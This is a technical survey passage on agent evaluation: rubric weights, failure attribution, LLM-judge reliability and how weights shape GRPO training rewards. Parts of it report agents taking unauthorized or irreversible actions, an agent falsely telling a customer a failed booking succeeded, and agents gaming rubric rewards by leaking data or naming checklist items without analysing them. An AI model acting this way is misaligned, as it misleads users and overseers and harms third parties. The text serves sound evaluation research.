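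This helps only if the graph is right. On the medical benchmark, a graph with randomly rearranged arrows did slightly worse than no graph. Human reviewers accepted 92% of a sample of 180 arrows, but they did not look for missing ones. The experiments also covered only written answers. An agent's later actions depend on its earlier ones, so agent rubrics probably contain more dependencies. Someone would have to check a graph of those dependencies against recorded runs.

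### Flaws that successful runs share

A developer who reads only failed runs will find many flaws, some of which are just as common in successful runs. To find out which flaws are more common in failed runs, the developer can compare P(flag | failure), the fraction of failed runs with a given flaw, with P(flag | success), the fraction of successful runs with it.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, made this comparison on two agent benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking, and the study also used 33 web-search tasks from AssistantBench. The agents used o4-mini for the first benchmark and GPT-4.1 for the second, both now old models. A GPT-5 judge read the record of each run and flagged violations in six categories, without knowing whether the run had succeeded.

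| Flaw | TAU-bench: failed runs | TAU-bench: successful runs | AssistantBench: failed runs | AssistantBench: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departing from the user's intent | 63% | 42% | 77% | 100% |
| Poor error awareness and recovery | 68% | 68% | 52% | 50% |
| Inconsistent state tracking | 53% | 19% | 45% | 50% |
| Incorrect tool use | 32% | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| Poor choice of tool | 26% | 29% | 48% | 0% |
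| Departing from the plan | 21% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

Poor error recovery was the most common flaw in the failed TAU-bench runs, but it was equally common in the successful ones. Ranking repairs by a count of failures alone would still put it first. State tracking, which means keeping a consistent picture of details like the booking and the user's constraints, is a better candidate for repair. It went wrong 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Agents succeeded in 38% of the runs with this flaw and 74% of those without it.

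Incorrect tool use was more common in successes than in failures. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that many of these errors were minor and recoverable, and that the agents making them may have been trying more complex operations.

The samples are small. The state-tracking percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper's summary of results lists 22 failures and 28 successes. Fisher's exact test on the 19/31 split gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence when there are six categories to compare. AssistantBench had only two successful runs. Poor tool choice, which the researchers call a decisive failure mode, appeared in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. If the 15 flags were assigned to the 33 runs at random, there would be a 29% chance that neither success was flagged.

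The comparison also needs a measure of success that is separate from the rubric. In TAU-bench, a program provides this by checking the final state of the database against the correct state. If "success" meant meeting every criterion, no successful run could have a flaw, and every flaw would appear to cause failure.

Even if a flaw is reliably much more common in failed runs than in successful ones, that would not prove it caused the failures. Difficult tasks, for example, may cause both poor state tracking and failure. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task removes much of this problem. Restarting a failed run from just before the flaw, with that step corrected, tests the cause directly. A flaw that is equally common in failed and successful runs may still cause failures on hard tasks, even if it is harmless on easy ones.

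More elaborate attribution methods still need such a test. Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict success on TAU-bench from the six flags, then ranked the flags with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Incorrect tool use ranked third, almost level with state tracking, even though it was more common in successful runs. SHAP divides the model's prediction among the flags, and a flaw can help predict success even if it isn't worth fixing. The researchers describe these attributions as correlative.

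### Judges that miss some errors more often than others

A dimension's measured error rate depends on the judge as well as the agent. If a judge misses half of all safety violations but few other errors, safety will look less important than it is.

Ye and colleagues tested this in Claw-Eval, whose score includes a safety gate. They gave a language-model judge the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the source code of the benchmark's own grader. They withheld the simulated services' logs and the record of files left at the end. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that the benchmark's rule-based checks had found. It missed only 15 of 118 robustness issues (13%), which often appear in the transcript as error codes.

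Even when the judge had the rule and the relevant records, it did not reliably apply one to the other, and it sometimes explained away the agent's behaviour. This was a bigger problem than the missing evidence. When the researchers added the service logs, the judge still missed the same 12 violations, missed one more robustness issue, and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs. The missed violations included unauthorized transactions and irreversible actions taken before the user had confirmed them.

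In a larger comparison with all 14 models, the judge missed a similar share of safety violations, 37 of 96 (39%, 95% confidence interval 29% to 49%). Its miss rate for robustness rose to 18.5%. Human reviewers, who did not know which method had flagged each case, agreed with the rule-based checks on all 12 of the original safety disagreements and on 13 of the 15 robustness ones. These rates cover only violations that someone had written a rule to detect.

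The effect on a loss division is easy to calculate if the judge's error rates are known. Let e be the true error rate of a dimension, m the fraction of errors the judge misses, and f the fraction of correct cases it wrongly flags. The measured error rate e′ is then:

e′ = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

Solving for the true rate gives e = (e′ − f)/(1 − m − f). Suppose the refund agent's judge misses 44% of safety errors, raises no false alarms, and makes no mistakes on the other dimensions. The measured safety error rate of 10% then implies a true rate of 18%. Safety's lost points rise from 0.02 to 0.036, and its share of the total loss rises from 8% to 14%.

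The correction fails if the judge is bad enough. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, divide a judge's mistakes into false passes, where it accepts a failed run, and false fails, where it rejects a successful one. Their method, RubricForge, has a model revise a judge's rubric using runs the judge got wrong and their true outcomes. They tested the result on 62 new runs from TAU-bench's retail and airline tasks.

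| Judge's rubric | False passes (of 52 failed runs) | False fails (of 10 successful runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 9 | 8 |
| RubricForge | 6 | 8 |

The revised rubric eliminated three false passes without adding any mistakes. The overall difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.248), and the same small 7-billion-parameter model was both agent and judge. Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter most because they can lead a developer to release a broken agent, while a false fail only leads to a retry. That may be true when the judge decides what to release, but in a diagnosis, false fails count as losses that the agent never incurred. Here, both rubrics rejected eight of the ten successes.

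The generic judge accepted 20% of the successful runs and 17% of the failed ones, so its verdict barely distinguishes success from failure. The correction formula would divide by the difference between these rates, about 0.03, which would multiply any sampling error in the measured rate more than thirtyfold, and only a better judge would fix this.

The error rate also varies across tasks. The generic judge falsely passed 7 of 16 failed airline runs but only 2 of 36 retail ones. A judge can also detect a failure but give the wrong reason for it. In one of the three runs that the revised rubric caught, a booking call returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge rejected the run mainly under "successful authentication", so a developer who relied on that label would have looked for a login problem.

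Ye and colleagues use an ordinary program for every requirement that can be written as a rule, and a language model for the rest. For the criteria the model judges, people need to label a sample from each dimension and estimate m and f separately, because a single agreement figure can hide a high miss rate. If 5% of runs contain a violation, a judge that misses 44% of them and raises no false alarms still agrees with the truth 98% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore recommends measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. One such measure, Cohen's kappa, would be about 0.70 in this example. The same study found that model judges agree more on observable behaviour, such as whether a request was refused, than on criteria that require interpretation.

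### Dimensions too noisy or too similar to separate

Some differences between dimensions are too small to distinguish from chance. Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks, each with one correctness criterion and one safety criterion, and misses 20% of the correctness criteria and 10% of the safety criteria. If the misses are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

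The judge may also add noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each judgment 50 times and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to inconsistency across a judge's repeated judgments. Precise criteria greatly reduce the problem. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which used exam answers with an explicit marking scheme, the choice of judge contributed only 0.2% of the variance. Reliability can also vary between dimensions of the same rubric. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliability values of 0.70 to 0.87 for the naturalness, coherence and engagingness of conversations, but lower reliability for understandability.

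Test designers have long faced the same question about subscores, such as separate marks for algebra and geometry on a mathematics test. A subscore's reliability is the fraction of its variance that comes from real differences between students rather than noise. The total score covers more questions, so it is usually more reliable than a subscore. If algebra and geometry ability are closely related, the total may predict a student's true algebra ability better than the algebra mark does.

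The statistician Shelby Haberman turned this into a criterion. A subscore adds information only if its reliability exceeds the squared correlation between the true subscore and the observed total. Both quantities measure how much of the variation in true ability a score can predict.

Suppose two equally weighted dimensions have the same variance, a reliability of 0.6 each, and independent errors. If the true abilities have a correlation of 0.9, the total predicts 70% of the variation in either ability, while the dimension's own score predicts 60%. Reporting the dimensions separately would give readers a worse estimate of each ability than the total does. If the true correlation is only 0.3, the total predicts 43%, so the separate scores are worth having. In an agent benchmark, the systems being compared take the place of the students, and many benchmarks compare only ten or so, which is too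 few to estimate these correlations well.

When a single judge scores every dimension, its errors are probably not independent. A judge that favors an answer overall may score it too highly on every dimension, which psychologists call the halo effect. This makes the dimensions look more alike than they are. Chen and colleagues warn that adding dimensions to a rubric creates more opportunities for this kind of interference.

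Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the effect with 12 model judges and 977 Brazilian exam essays, each scored on five competencies. The raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. Much of this correlation was real, because good writers tend to be good at several things. After a statistical model removed the effects of essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, the average correlation was still 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

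People show halo effects too. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the models might have stronger halo effects than trained human raters, but the two groups scored different essays on different competencies. When models and people scored the same traits of the same essays, no model had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether the models are worse than people.

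Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the median remaining correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper judges, though one did not improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges one criterion at a time in its main experiments for the same reason. Repeating a call and averaging the results makes a score more stable, but Sunkavalli found that it does not remove a judge's bias.

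Changing the judge can also look like a change in the agent. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. Developers who track a dimension over time should keep the judge's version fixed or regularly rescore a fixed set of outputs. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes in the study with high probability, while detecting the smallest change took about 100.

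Before acting on how the loss is divided among dimensions, a developer can check whether the division is stable by drawing many random samples of tasks, with replacement, and recalculating each dimension's share in every sample. Each sampled task should keep all its criteria, because one early mistake can fail several at once. If two dimensions often swap ranks between samples, the benchmark has too few tasks to rank them, and the developer should report them as tied or combine them.

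## What a weight can mean, and what makes it post hoc

A division of the loss depends on chosen weights, so it can mislead even when it is stable from sample to sample. Completeness accounts for half of the refund agent's loss only if 0.3 is the right weight for it, and that depends on what the weight is supposed to measure. Designers use weights to express how much a requirement matters to the user, how much harm a failure does, how often failures happen, or how well a criterion separates strong systems from weak ones. A requirement can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

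### Importance and severity

The most familiar meaning of a weight is importance to the user. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks from daily life and work, annotators weight each criterion from 0 to 1 by how much it matters for fulfilling the user's request. The judge also sees a "must have" or "nice to have" label, but the label isn't used to calculate the score.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gets importance weights from a language model that compares two criteria at a time and picks the one whose failure should reduce an answer's credit more. The model receives only the user's prompt and the full rubric. Its instructions prohibit guessing at candidate answers, human preferences or the results of automatic checks.

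Severity is how much harm a failure could cause. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures it for medical advice, using 100 cases drawn from real consultations between physicians and specialists. Three physicians rate each possible action from 1 to 9. A 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, a 1 means taking it could, and ratings near the middle have no harm tier. An action enters the severe tier only if all three physicians put it there.

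Importance and severity often go together, but they can differ when the harm falls on someone else. For example, a customer who wants a refund cares most about the amount, but if the agent's reply reveals another customer's address, it harms someone who never made a request.

Some scales combine the two. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, uses weights from −3 to +3. The highest weight is for elements without which a response is fundamentally flawed, and the lowest is for errors that make it actively harmful or completely invalid. In *PRBench* (2025), experts in finance and law choose a level from "critically important" to "critically detrimental" and then a weight between −10 and 10. In a weighted sum, a +3 cancels a −3, so a response can make up for a harmful error by including one essential point. The annotators rated each criterion separately, and the scale did not require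 them to judge whether that exchange was fair.

Severity ratings may also give only an order, with no meaningful distances between the levels. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5, where telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5 and suggesting a saline rinse is a 1. Adding the ratings would make five saline rinse suggestions as bad as the insulin advice. The study therefore takes the highest severity in a response as its overall risk, and separately counts how many kinds of risk are present. Anyone who wants a weighted sum has to choose the distances, as Wu and colleagues do when they weight mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1:8:24.

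### Frequency and discrimination

A system's error rate is a poor indicator of how severe its errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) rated the errors of 21 open-weight models on a continuous severity scale and found that models with the same accuracy differed substantially in error severity.

*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets its weights partly by frequency. The benchmark follows an agent through a whole online medical consultation and gives history taking a weight of 0.55, diagnosis 0.20, treatment planning 0.15 and follow-up questions 0.10. One of its stated rules is to give more weight to stages whose errors account for a larger proportion of clinical adverse events. That rule reflects where care goes wrong for patients, which may not be where the tested models fail most. Follow-up has the smallest weight, although it was generally the weakest stage for the 19 models.

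The weights have other justifications too. Qiao and colleagues want to emphasize the process of consultation over its outcome, and they give more weight to metrics that correlate with clinical outcomes. A reader can't tell from the 0.55 alone how much each reason contributed to it.

Weights based on a model's own error rates count frequency twice, because the shortfall identity already multiplies each weight by an error rate. Completeness would account for 57% of the refund agent's loss with equal weights, but 76% with weights proportional to the agent's error rates. Weights based on severity avoid this problem, because multiplying an error rate by the harm of a typical error gives the expected harm, provided the differences between severity numbers are meaningful.

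A weight can also reflect discrimination, the power of a criterion to separate strong systems from weak ones. The idea comes from item response theory, a branch of test statistics. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to rubrics by modelling the probability that an output meets a criterion as:

P = F(a(z − b))

Here z is the output's overall quality, b is the criterion's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z = b. Suppose F is the standard logistic curve, b is 0, a strong output has quality 1, and a weak one has quality −1. With a = 2, the strong output meets the criterion 88% of the time and the weak one 12%. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the verdict is much weaker evidence of quality.

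Discrimination is a good weight for estimating a single underlying ability. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) plotted models' estimated abilities against their average scores on questions about government and politics. Models with similar average scores fell into several bands. The bands largely disappeared when the researchers weighted each question by its discrimination, as the statistical model predicts.

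But discrimination is a poor guide to importance. If every agent protects customers' data, the privacy criterion can't separate them and gets a weight near zero, even if it is the requirement the company cares about most. Its discrimination would rise if weaker agents that leaked data were added to the comparison. Designers can assess importance and severity before any agent runs, but they need results to estimate discrimination.

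### Two tests for a post hoc weight

A weight is post hoc if whoever chose it had already seen the results that it is used to score or interpret. Two questions help to establish this:

- **Timing:** did they fix the weight before or after those results existed?
- **Information:** would different results have led them to a different weight?

A weight is post hoc in the full sense if someone chose it after the results were in and the results influenced the choice. It is post hoc only relative to particular results, so the same weight can be post hoc for one experiment and not for the next.

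A dated file can prove when a designer fixed a weight, but designers may not know themselves how much a table of results influenced their choice. This is a good reason to fix weights before any agent runs, as *FinEvo-Bench* does, because there are no results yet to influence the choice.

A weight set after the results are in can still be set without using them. If someone ran the weighting procedure from *Not All Criteria Matter* after a benchmark was finished, the model would be given only the prompts and rubrics. The remaining risk is that a person who has seen the results decides whether to keep the weights the model produced.

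| Case | Fixed after the results? | Informed by the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write weights before the runs, and analysts first use them afterwards | No | No |
| Analysts pick one of several prewritten sets after the runs | The sets, no; the choice, yes | Possibly |
| Designers revise weights after a pilot and apply them to new runs | No | Only through the pilot |
| Researchers fit weights to one model's errors and apply them to a later model | No | Only through errors the models share |
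| Researchers estimate discrimination from the runs they are scoring | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, the date of first use makes no difference. The second case is less clear. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) offers three sets of weights and tells users to choose the one that fits the type of task. If they choose before seeing any scores, the weights are not post hoc. If they first compare the scores under all three sets, the choice is post hoc even though the sets existed before the scores, and they could pick whichever set favors the result they want.

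*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives an example of a revision based on earlier results. Its scenarios include people dealing with loneliness, burnout and conflict in relationships. For each of 30 scenarios, the researchers correlated seven models' scores with the same models' totals on the other scenarios. They marked the five scenarios with correlations below 0.2 as candidates for removal from the next version.

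Removing a scenario gives it a weight of zero. That weight would be post hoc for the first version's results but not for new models tested on the second version. If the same seven models took the second version, however, their scores on the remaining 25 scenarios would probably be similar, so the weights would in effect still be post hoc even though they were set before the new results. The revision could also be a mistake, because with only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.2 runs from about −0.65 to 0.83.

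Similar reasoning applies to weights fitted to another model's errors. The weights are close to an independent choice if the two models have little in common. But if one is a slightly updated version of the other, the first model's errors predict the second's well, and the weights are almost as well informed as if they had been fitted to the second model directly. A report should therefore name the model and tasks used to fit the weights, as well as the date.

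Results can also inform just part of a weight. In the medical benchmark by Wu and colleagues, physicians decided which errors were severe, but the researchers chose the ratio 1:8:24 through a grid search for stable rankings. The distances between the tiers therefore depend partly on how the systems scored, although their order comes from expert judgment. Qiao and colleagues say they calibrated their weights on both model evaluation data and clinical data, but don't state how much each contributed. Results therefore informed their weights at least partly, even though the stated reasons are clinical.

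It also matters whether the choice was informed by the judge's errors or the agents'. In MBABench-2.0, the spreadsheet benchmark, Poeltl and colleagues had experts regrade 12 real attempts and found that the judge wrongly flagged 1.82% of satisfied criteria. They considered this rate when deciding how many violations a passing workbook may have, and calculated that a perfect workbook would pass 94.6% of the time. These limits depend on results, but using the judge's errors to set a limit is very different from raising it because agents kept exceeding it.

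### Checking weights against a panel

If a weight is meant to express importance, other experts can disagree with it. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, turn this into a set of measurements. A panel of N members votes on whether each criterion is essential. If n members vote yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

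The ratio runs from −1, when nobody considers the criterion essential, to +1, when everybody does. Criteria with a positive ratio form the rubric's core.

Suppose each of the refund agent's dimensions has one criterion, and five experts vote on them.

| Criterion | Weight | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund | 0.5 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Updated record | 0.3 | 2 | −0.2 |
| No leaked data | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |

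The first check is the rank correlation between the weights and the panel's ratios, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed. Here it is −0.5, because privacy ranks first in the panel's ratios and last in the rubric's weights.

The second measure is failure score retention, the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. An agent that leaks data but does everything else right keeps 0.8, and one that gets only the refund wrong keeps 0.5, so the retention is 0.8. A third measure, the core criteria's share of the total weight, is 0.7.

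Aich and colleagues applied these checks to 60 expert-written rubrics from two agent benchmarks, one of professional work and one of command-line tasks. In 12 rubrics, the panel rated every criterion equally, so there was no order to compare. The average rank correlation for the other 48 was 0.195. The correlation was negative for 10 of them, meaning those rubrics tended to give more weight to criteria the panel considered less essential.

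This is some evidence that expert weights can be badly ordered, but it isn't strong evidence against any one of the ten rubrics. The panel was GPT-5.5 playing five experts, who may share the same misjudgments. A slightly negative rank correlation could also easily be noise, because for a rubric of 20 criteria its standard error is roughly 0.23 when the weights and votes are unrelated.

Average failure score retention was 0.95, which is exactly the retention of any rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, however well its designers chose them. Retention this high means that long rubrics allow a lot of compensation, and designers who find that unacceptable for a core requirement may need a gate.

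To test the measures, the researchers moved weight from core criteria to others in 35 rubrics. The average rank correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.52 at the mildest level and then barely changed, even though the core's share of the weight kept falling, from 0.72 to 0.47, 0.25 and finally 0.08. The correlation therefore detects a wrong order but not how far the weights are off. Of 17 other quality measures, which mostly assess the criteria's wording and coverage, 16 did not change at all, so a rubric with bad weights can still look sound to someone who reads only its criteria.

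This panel is suitable only for importance weights. A discrimination weight could rank criteria quite differently from the panel without being wrong, and checking a severity weight requires people who rate harm. The physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues rated harm independently, and their three ratings of an action fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time.

### Written weight and effective influence

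Even a weight that every expert accepts may have little effect on which system comes out ahead. Effective influence is how much a dimension actually moves the total, and it depends on how much the systems differ on that dimension and on how the dimensions correlate. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied this in composite scores for countries and universities. They measure influence with Karl Pearson's correlation ratio:

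Sᵢ = V(E[y | xᵢ]) / V(y)

The denominator is the variance of the total score y across the things being ranked. The numerator is the variance of the average total at each value of component xᵢ. The ratio is the fraction by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if component i were fixed. If the components are uncorrelated, the ratio simplifies to wᵢ²σᵢ² divided by the sum of w²σ² over all components, where σ is a component's standard deviation.

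Suppose a benchmark gives safety a weight of 0.7 and correctness a weight of 0.3. Safety pass rates average 0.60 with a standard deviation of only 0.02 across agents, while correctness averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the two are uncorrelated:

- Safety: 0.7² × 0.02² = 0.000196, or 9% of the variance
- Correctness: 0.3² × 0.15² = 0.002025, or 91% of the variance

The average agent loses 0.28 to safety and 0.09 to correctness, so safety accounts for about three quarters of the lost points. But all the agents lose nearly the same amount to safety, so their ranking depends almost entirely on correctness. The written weight is the right one for dividing an agent's loss, but it poorly describes what separates the agents. A similar mismatch can arise in a training reward when attempts at the same task are compared.

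If the two pass rates are linearly related with a correlation of 0.6, safety's ratio rises from 0.09 to 0.56 and correctness's rises to 0.96, so the ratios now add up to more than 1. Most of safety's increase comes from its association with correctness, so a high ratio doesn't prove that a component moves the total by itself.

The 2009 Human Development Index, a United Nations score for countries, shows how extreme this can be. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the ratios for 142 countries.

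| Component | Written weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 |
| GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 |

Enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same ratio. The components correlate with one another at 0.70 to 0.81, so they rank the countries similarly, and the researchers call the weights "little more than cosmetic". The 2010 version weights its three components equally, and their ratios of 0.84 to 0.90 match the stated intention well.

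The 2008 university ranking from the Times Higher Education Supplement assigned a weight of 20% to the ratio of teachers to students. When Paruolo and colleagues rescaled the ranking's six correlation ratios to add up to 1, the teacher-student ratio's share was 9%. The 2008 Shanghai ranking assigned each indicator a weight of 10% or 20%, but the rescaled correlation ratios all fell between 14% and 19%.

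Agent benchmarks may behave like the 2009 index if capable agents tend to do better on every dimension. Rankings would then hardly change under different weights, as Ye and colleagues found in Claw-Eval. This stability is a reason to trust the ranking, but it isn't evidence that the weights are right.

Rescaling every component to the same variance removes only one source of the mismatch. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, all with equal variance. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, the ratio is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications.

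In *Purely analytic composites*, Beauducel and Kock (2026) correct for this by multiplying the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix. In the dean's case, publications would get 46% of the weight and the other two 27% each, which would make all three correlate equally with the total. When the intended shares of variance are unequal, the method starts from their square roots.

The correction can produce weights that are hard to defend. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give each component of five weighted-average indices its declared influence. In four of the indices, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a country or university would raise its score by doing worse on something the index is meant to value.

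The corrected weights also depend on the scores of the systems being compared, even if the intended influence was fixed in advance. Rescaling the scores can have the same effect without changing any written weight. MedConsultBench divides each metric by a multiple of its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the tested models. In the published results, that range is about 0.015 for the rate of severe drug interactions and 0.11 for the core diagnosis score. A difference of one percentage point in the interaction rate therefore moves the total nearly four times as far as the same difference in the diagnosis score, although the interaction rate has half the written weight. Adding a few models with very different interaction rates would change the relative effect of the two metrics for every model in the table.

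## How the same weight acts in a diagnosis and in a reward

A diagnostic weight applies to outputs that already exist. If one analyst gives safety a weight of 0.2 and another gives it 0.5, they will report different totals for the refund agent and may recommend different repairs. The agent's refunds and replies are the same for both. Anyone who has the verdicts can correct a bad weight by recalculating the totals.

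A reward weight applies to outputs that the policy hasn't produced yet. Training makes high-reward behavior more common, so the weights help determine what the next version of the agent does. The ratio of two weights sets how much the policy can lose on one dimension, for a given gain on another, and still earn a higher reward. If the weights are wrong, recalculating the scores with better ones describes the trained model more accurately but doesn't change it.

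### A weight as an exchange rate

Suppose the refund agent starts pasting the whole account log into its replies during training. The log lists everything the customer should hear about, which raises completeness from 0.60 to 0.80. It also sometimes includes other customers' details, which lowers safety from 0.90 to 0.70. Correctness stays at 0.80. The score changes by 0.20 times the completeness weight, minus 0.20 times the safety weight.

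| Weights (correctness / completeness / safety) | Score before | Score after | Change | Loss of safety that cancels a 0.01 gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.75 | −0.06 | 0.004 |
| 0.29 / 0.57 / 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.786 | +0.086 | 0.04 |

In a diagnosis, the three rows are different assessments of the same two versions of an agent. In a reward, a safety weight of 0.5 discourages the agent from pasting the log, while the other two sets of weights encourage it to do so.

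The weights in the last row are proportional to the agent's original error rates of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10, so they fairly summarize where the agent missed most often. Used in a reward, they penalize safety failures least because the agent has rarely made them so far, and they don't account for how much harm a leak does. The policy could lose almost four points of safety for every point of completeness it gains and still increase its reward.

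These weights also depend on when someone measures the errors. Once the agent pastes logs, its error rates are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, and weights proportional to them would be 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43. With those weights, going back to the old replies would raise the score by 0.029. Weights set before the agent starts pasting logs therefore reward the change, while weights set afterwards penalize it.

When the reward is a weighted sum, training can't distinguish between two attempts with the same total. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, shows that when GRPO uses such a sum, an attempt's separate rewards affect its training signal only through the total. With weights of 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for safety, an attempt that is 0.20 more complete and 0.30 less safe than another gets the same signal.

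The weights only partly determine which criteria are worth pursuing in training, because some criteria are much easier to meet than others. In an ordinary weighted sum, a criterion adds the same amount to the reward however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this makes the easiest criteria the rational target. For example, a correct triage decision and a reminder to stay hydrated may have equal weight, but only the triage decision takes clinical reasoning that the model may lack.

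The study measured this incentive before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed:

- Naming a checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.
- Recommending an unwarranted high-risk test raised it by 0.3, because no criterion prohibited one.
- Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9.

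A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about 1 point, so the last two changes are no larger than noise. An answer could drop its key advice, name one more item, and gain about 6 points. The edits show which changes raise the reward, but not how far training would push a policy toward making them.

### From rewards to updates in GRPO

GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, compares attempts at the same task. Suppose the refund agent makes four attempts at one request, and a judge checks one criterion from each dimension. The training software adds up the weights of the criteria that each attempt meets to get its reward R, and then calculates an advantage:

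Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

| Attempt | Correct refund (0.5) | Updated record (0.3) | No leaked data (0.2) | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Met | Missed | Met | 0.7 | +0.175 | +0.86 |
| 2 | Met | Missed | Missed | 0.5 | −0.025 | −0.12 |
| 3 | Missed | Missed | Met | 0.2 | −0.325 | −1.59 |
| 4 | Met | Missed | Met | 0.7 | +0.175 | +0.86 |

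The mean reward is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.205. The update makes the text and actions in attempts 1 and 4 more likely, and those in attempts 2 and 3 less likely. Standard GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to everything the agent wrote or did in it. In attempt 1, the agent never updated the record, so training reinforces that omission along with the correct refund.

### When every attempt fails the same criterion

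In a diagnosis of these four attempts, missed record updates are the largest part of the average shortfall, accounting for 0.30 of 0.475, or 63%. But the record update criterion adds nothing to any attempt's reward, so it doesn't affect the differences in reward between attempts, and GRPO trains only on those differences.

A developer might respond by doubling the criterion's weight to 0.6 and shrinking the other two in proportion. In the diagnosis, its share of the loss would rise to 86%. In training, the rewards would become 0.4, 0.286, 0.114 and 0.4. Every reward's distance from the mean would shrink by 43%, and so would the standard deviation, so the advantages would not change.

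In GRPO variants that don't divide by the standard deviation, the heavier weight would make every advantage 43% smaller. The agent would learn less about refunds and privacy from this group, and it would still learn nothing about updating records.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, derive the general result for agents that work across several simulated services, such as email and calendars. They write the GRPO update as a sum with one term per criterion. Each term is the criterion's share of the total weight multiplied by:

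gⱼ = the average over attempts of (bᵢⱼ − pⱼ) × zᵢ

Here bᵢⱼ is 1 if attempt i meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, pⱼ is the fraction of attempts that meet it, and zᵢ is the adjustment to the model that would make attempt i more likely. If every attempt fails, bᵢⱼ and pⱼ are both 0, so gⱼ is 0 whatever weight criterion j has. Their own method gives the most weight to the criteria that a group of attempts fails most often, and they acknowledge that it can't separate attempts on a criterion that every attempt fails.

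The mismatch between diagnosis and training is a matter of degree and depends on p, the share of attempts in a group that meet a criterion. A criterion with weight w accounts for w(1 − p) of the group's average loss, while its contribution to the reward has a standard deviation of w√(p(1 − p)). The loss is greatest when no attempt meets the criterion, but the standard deviation is zero in that case and peaks when half of the attempts meet it. This is the training version of effective influence, since a dimension can change the reward only as much as the attempts differ on it.

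If the attempts differ on just one criterion, its weight again makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that under a pass-or-fail reward, each successful attempt has an advantage of √(failures/successes), so one success among 16 attempts gets √15, or about 3.9. The same formula applies when a single rubric criterion separates the attempts. GRPO therefore already heavily emphasizes a rare success, and a weight matters only relative to other criteria that vary in the same group.

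Running more attempts can help when increasing the weight can't. If an agent meets a criterion with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this is at least 83.2% for any p from 0.2 to 0.8, the range in which *DRIFT* (2026) considers the signal reliable. If p is 0.05, the chance is 34% with eight attempts and 56% with 16. If p is 0.01, the chance is only 8% with eight attempts and 15% with 16.

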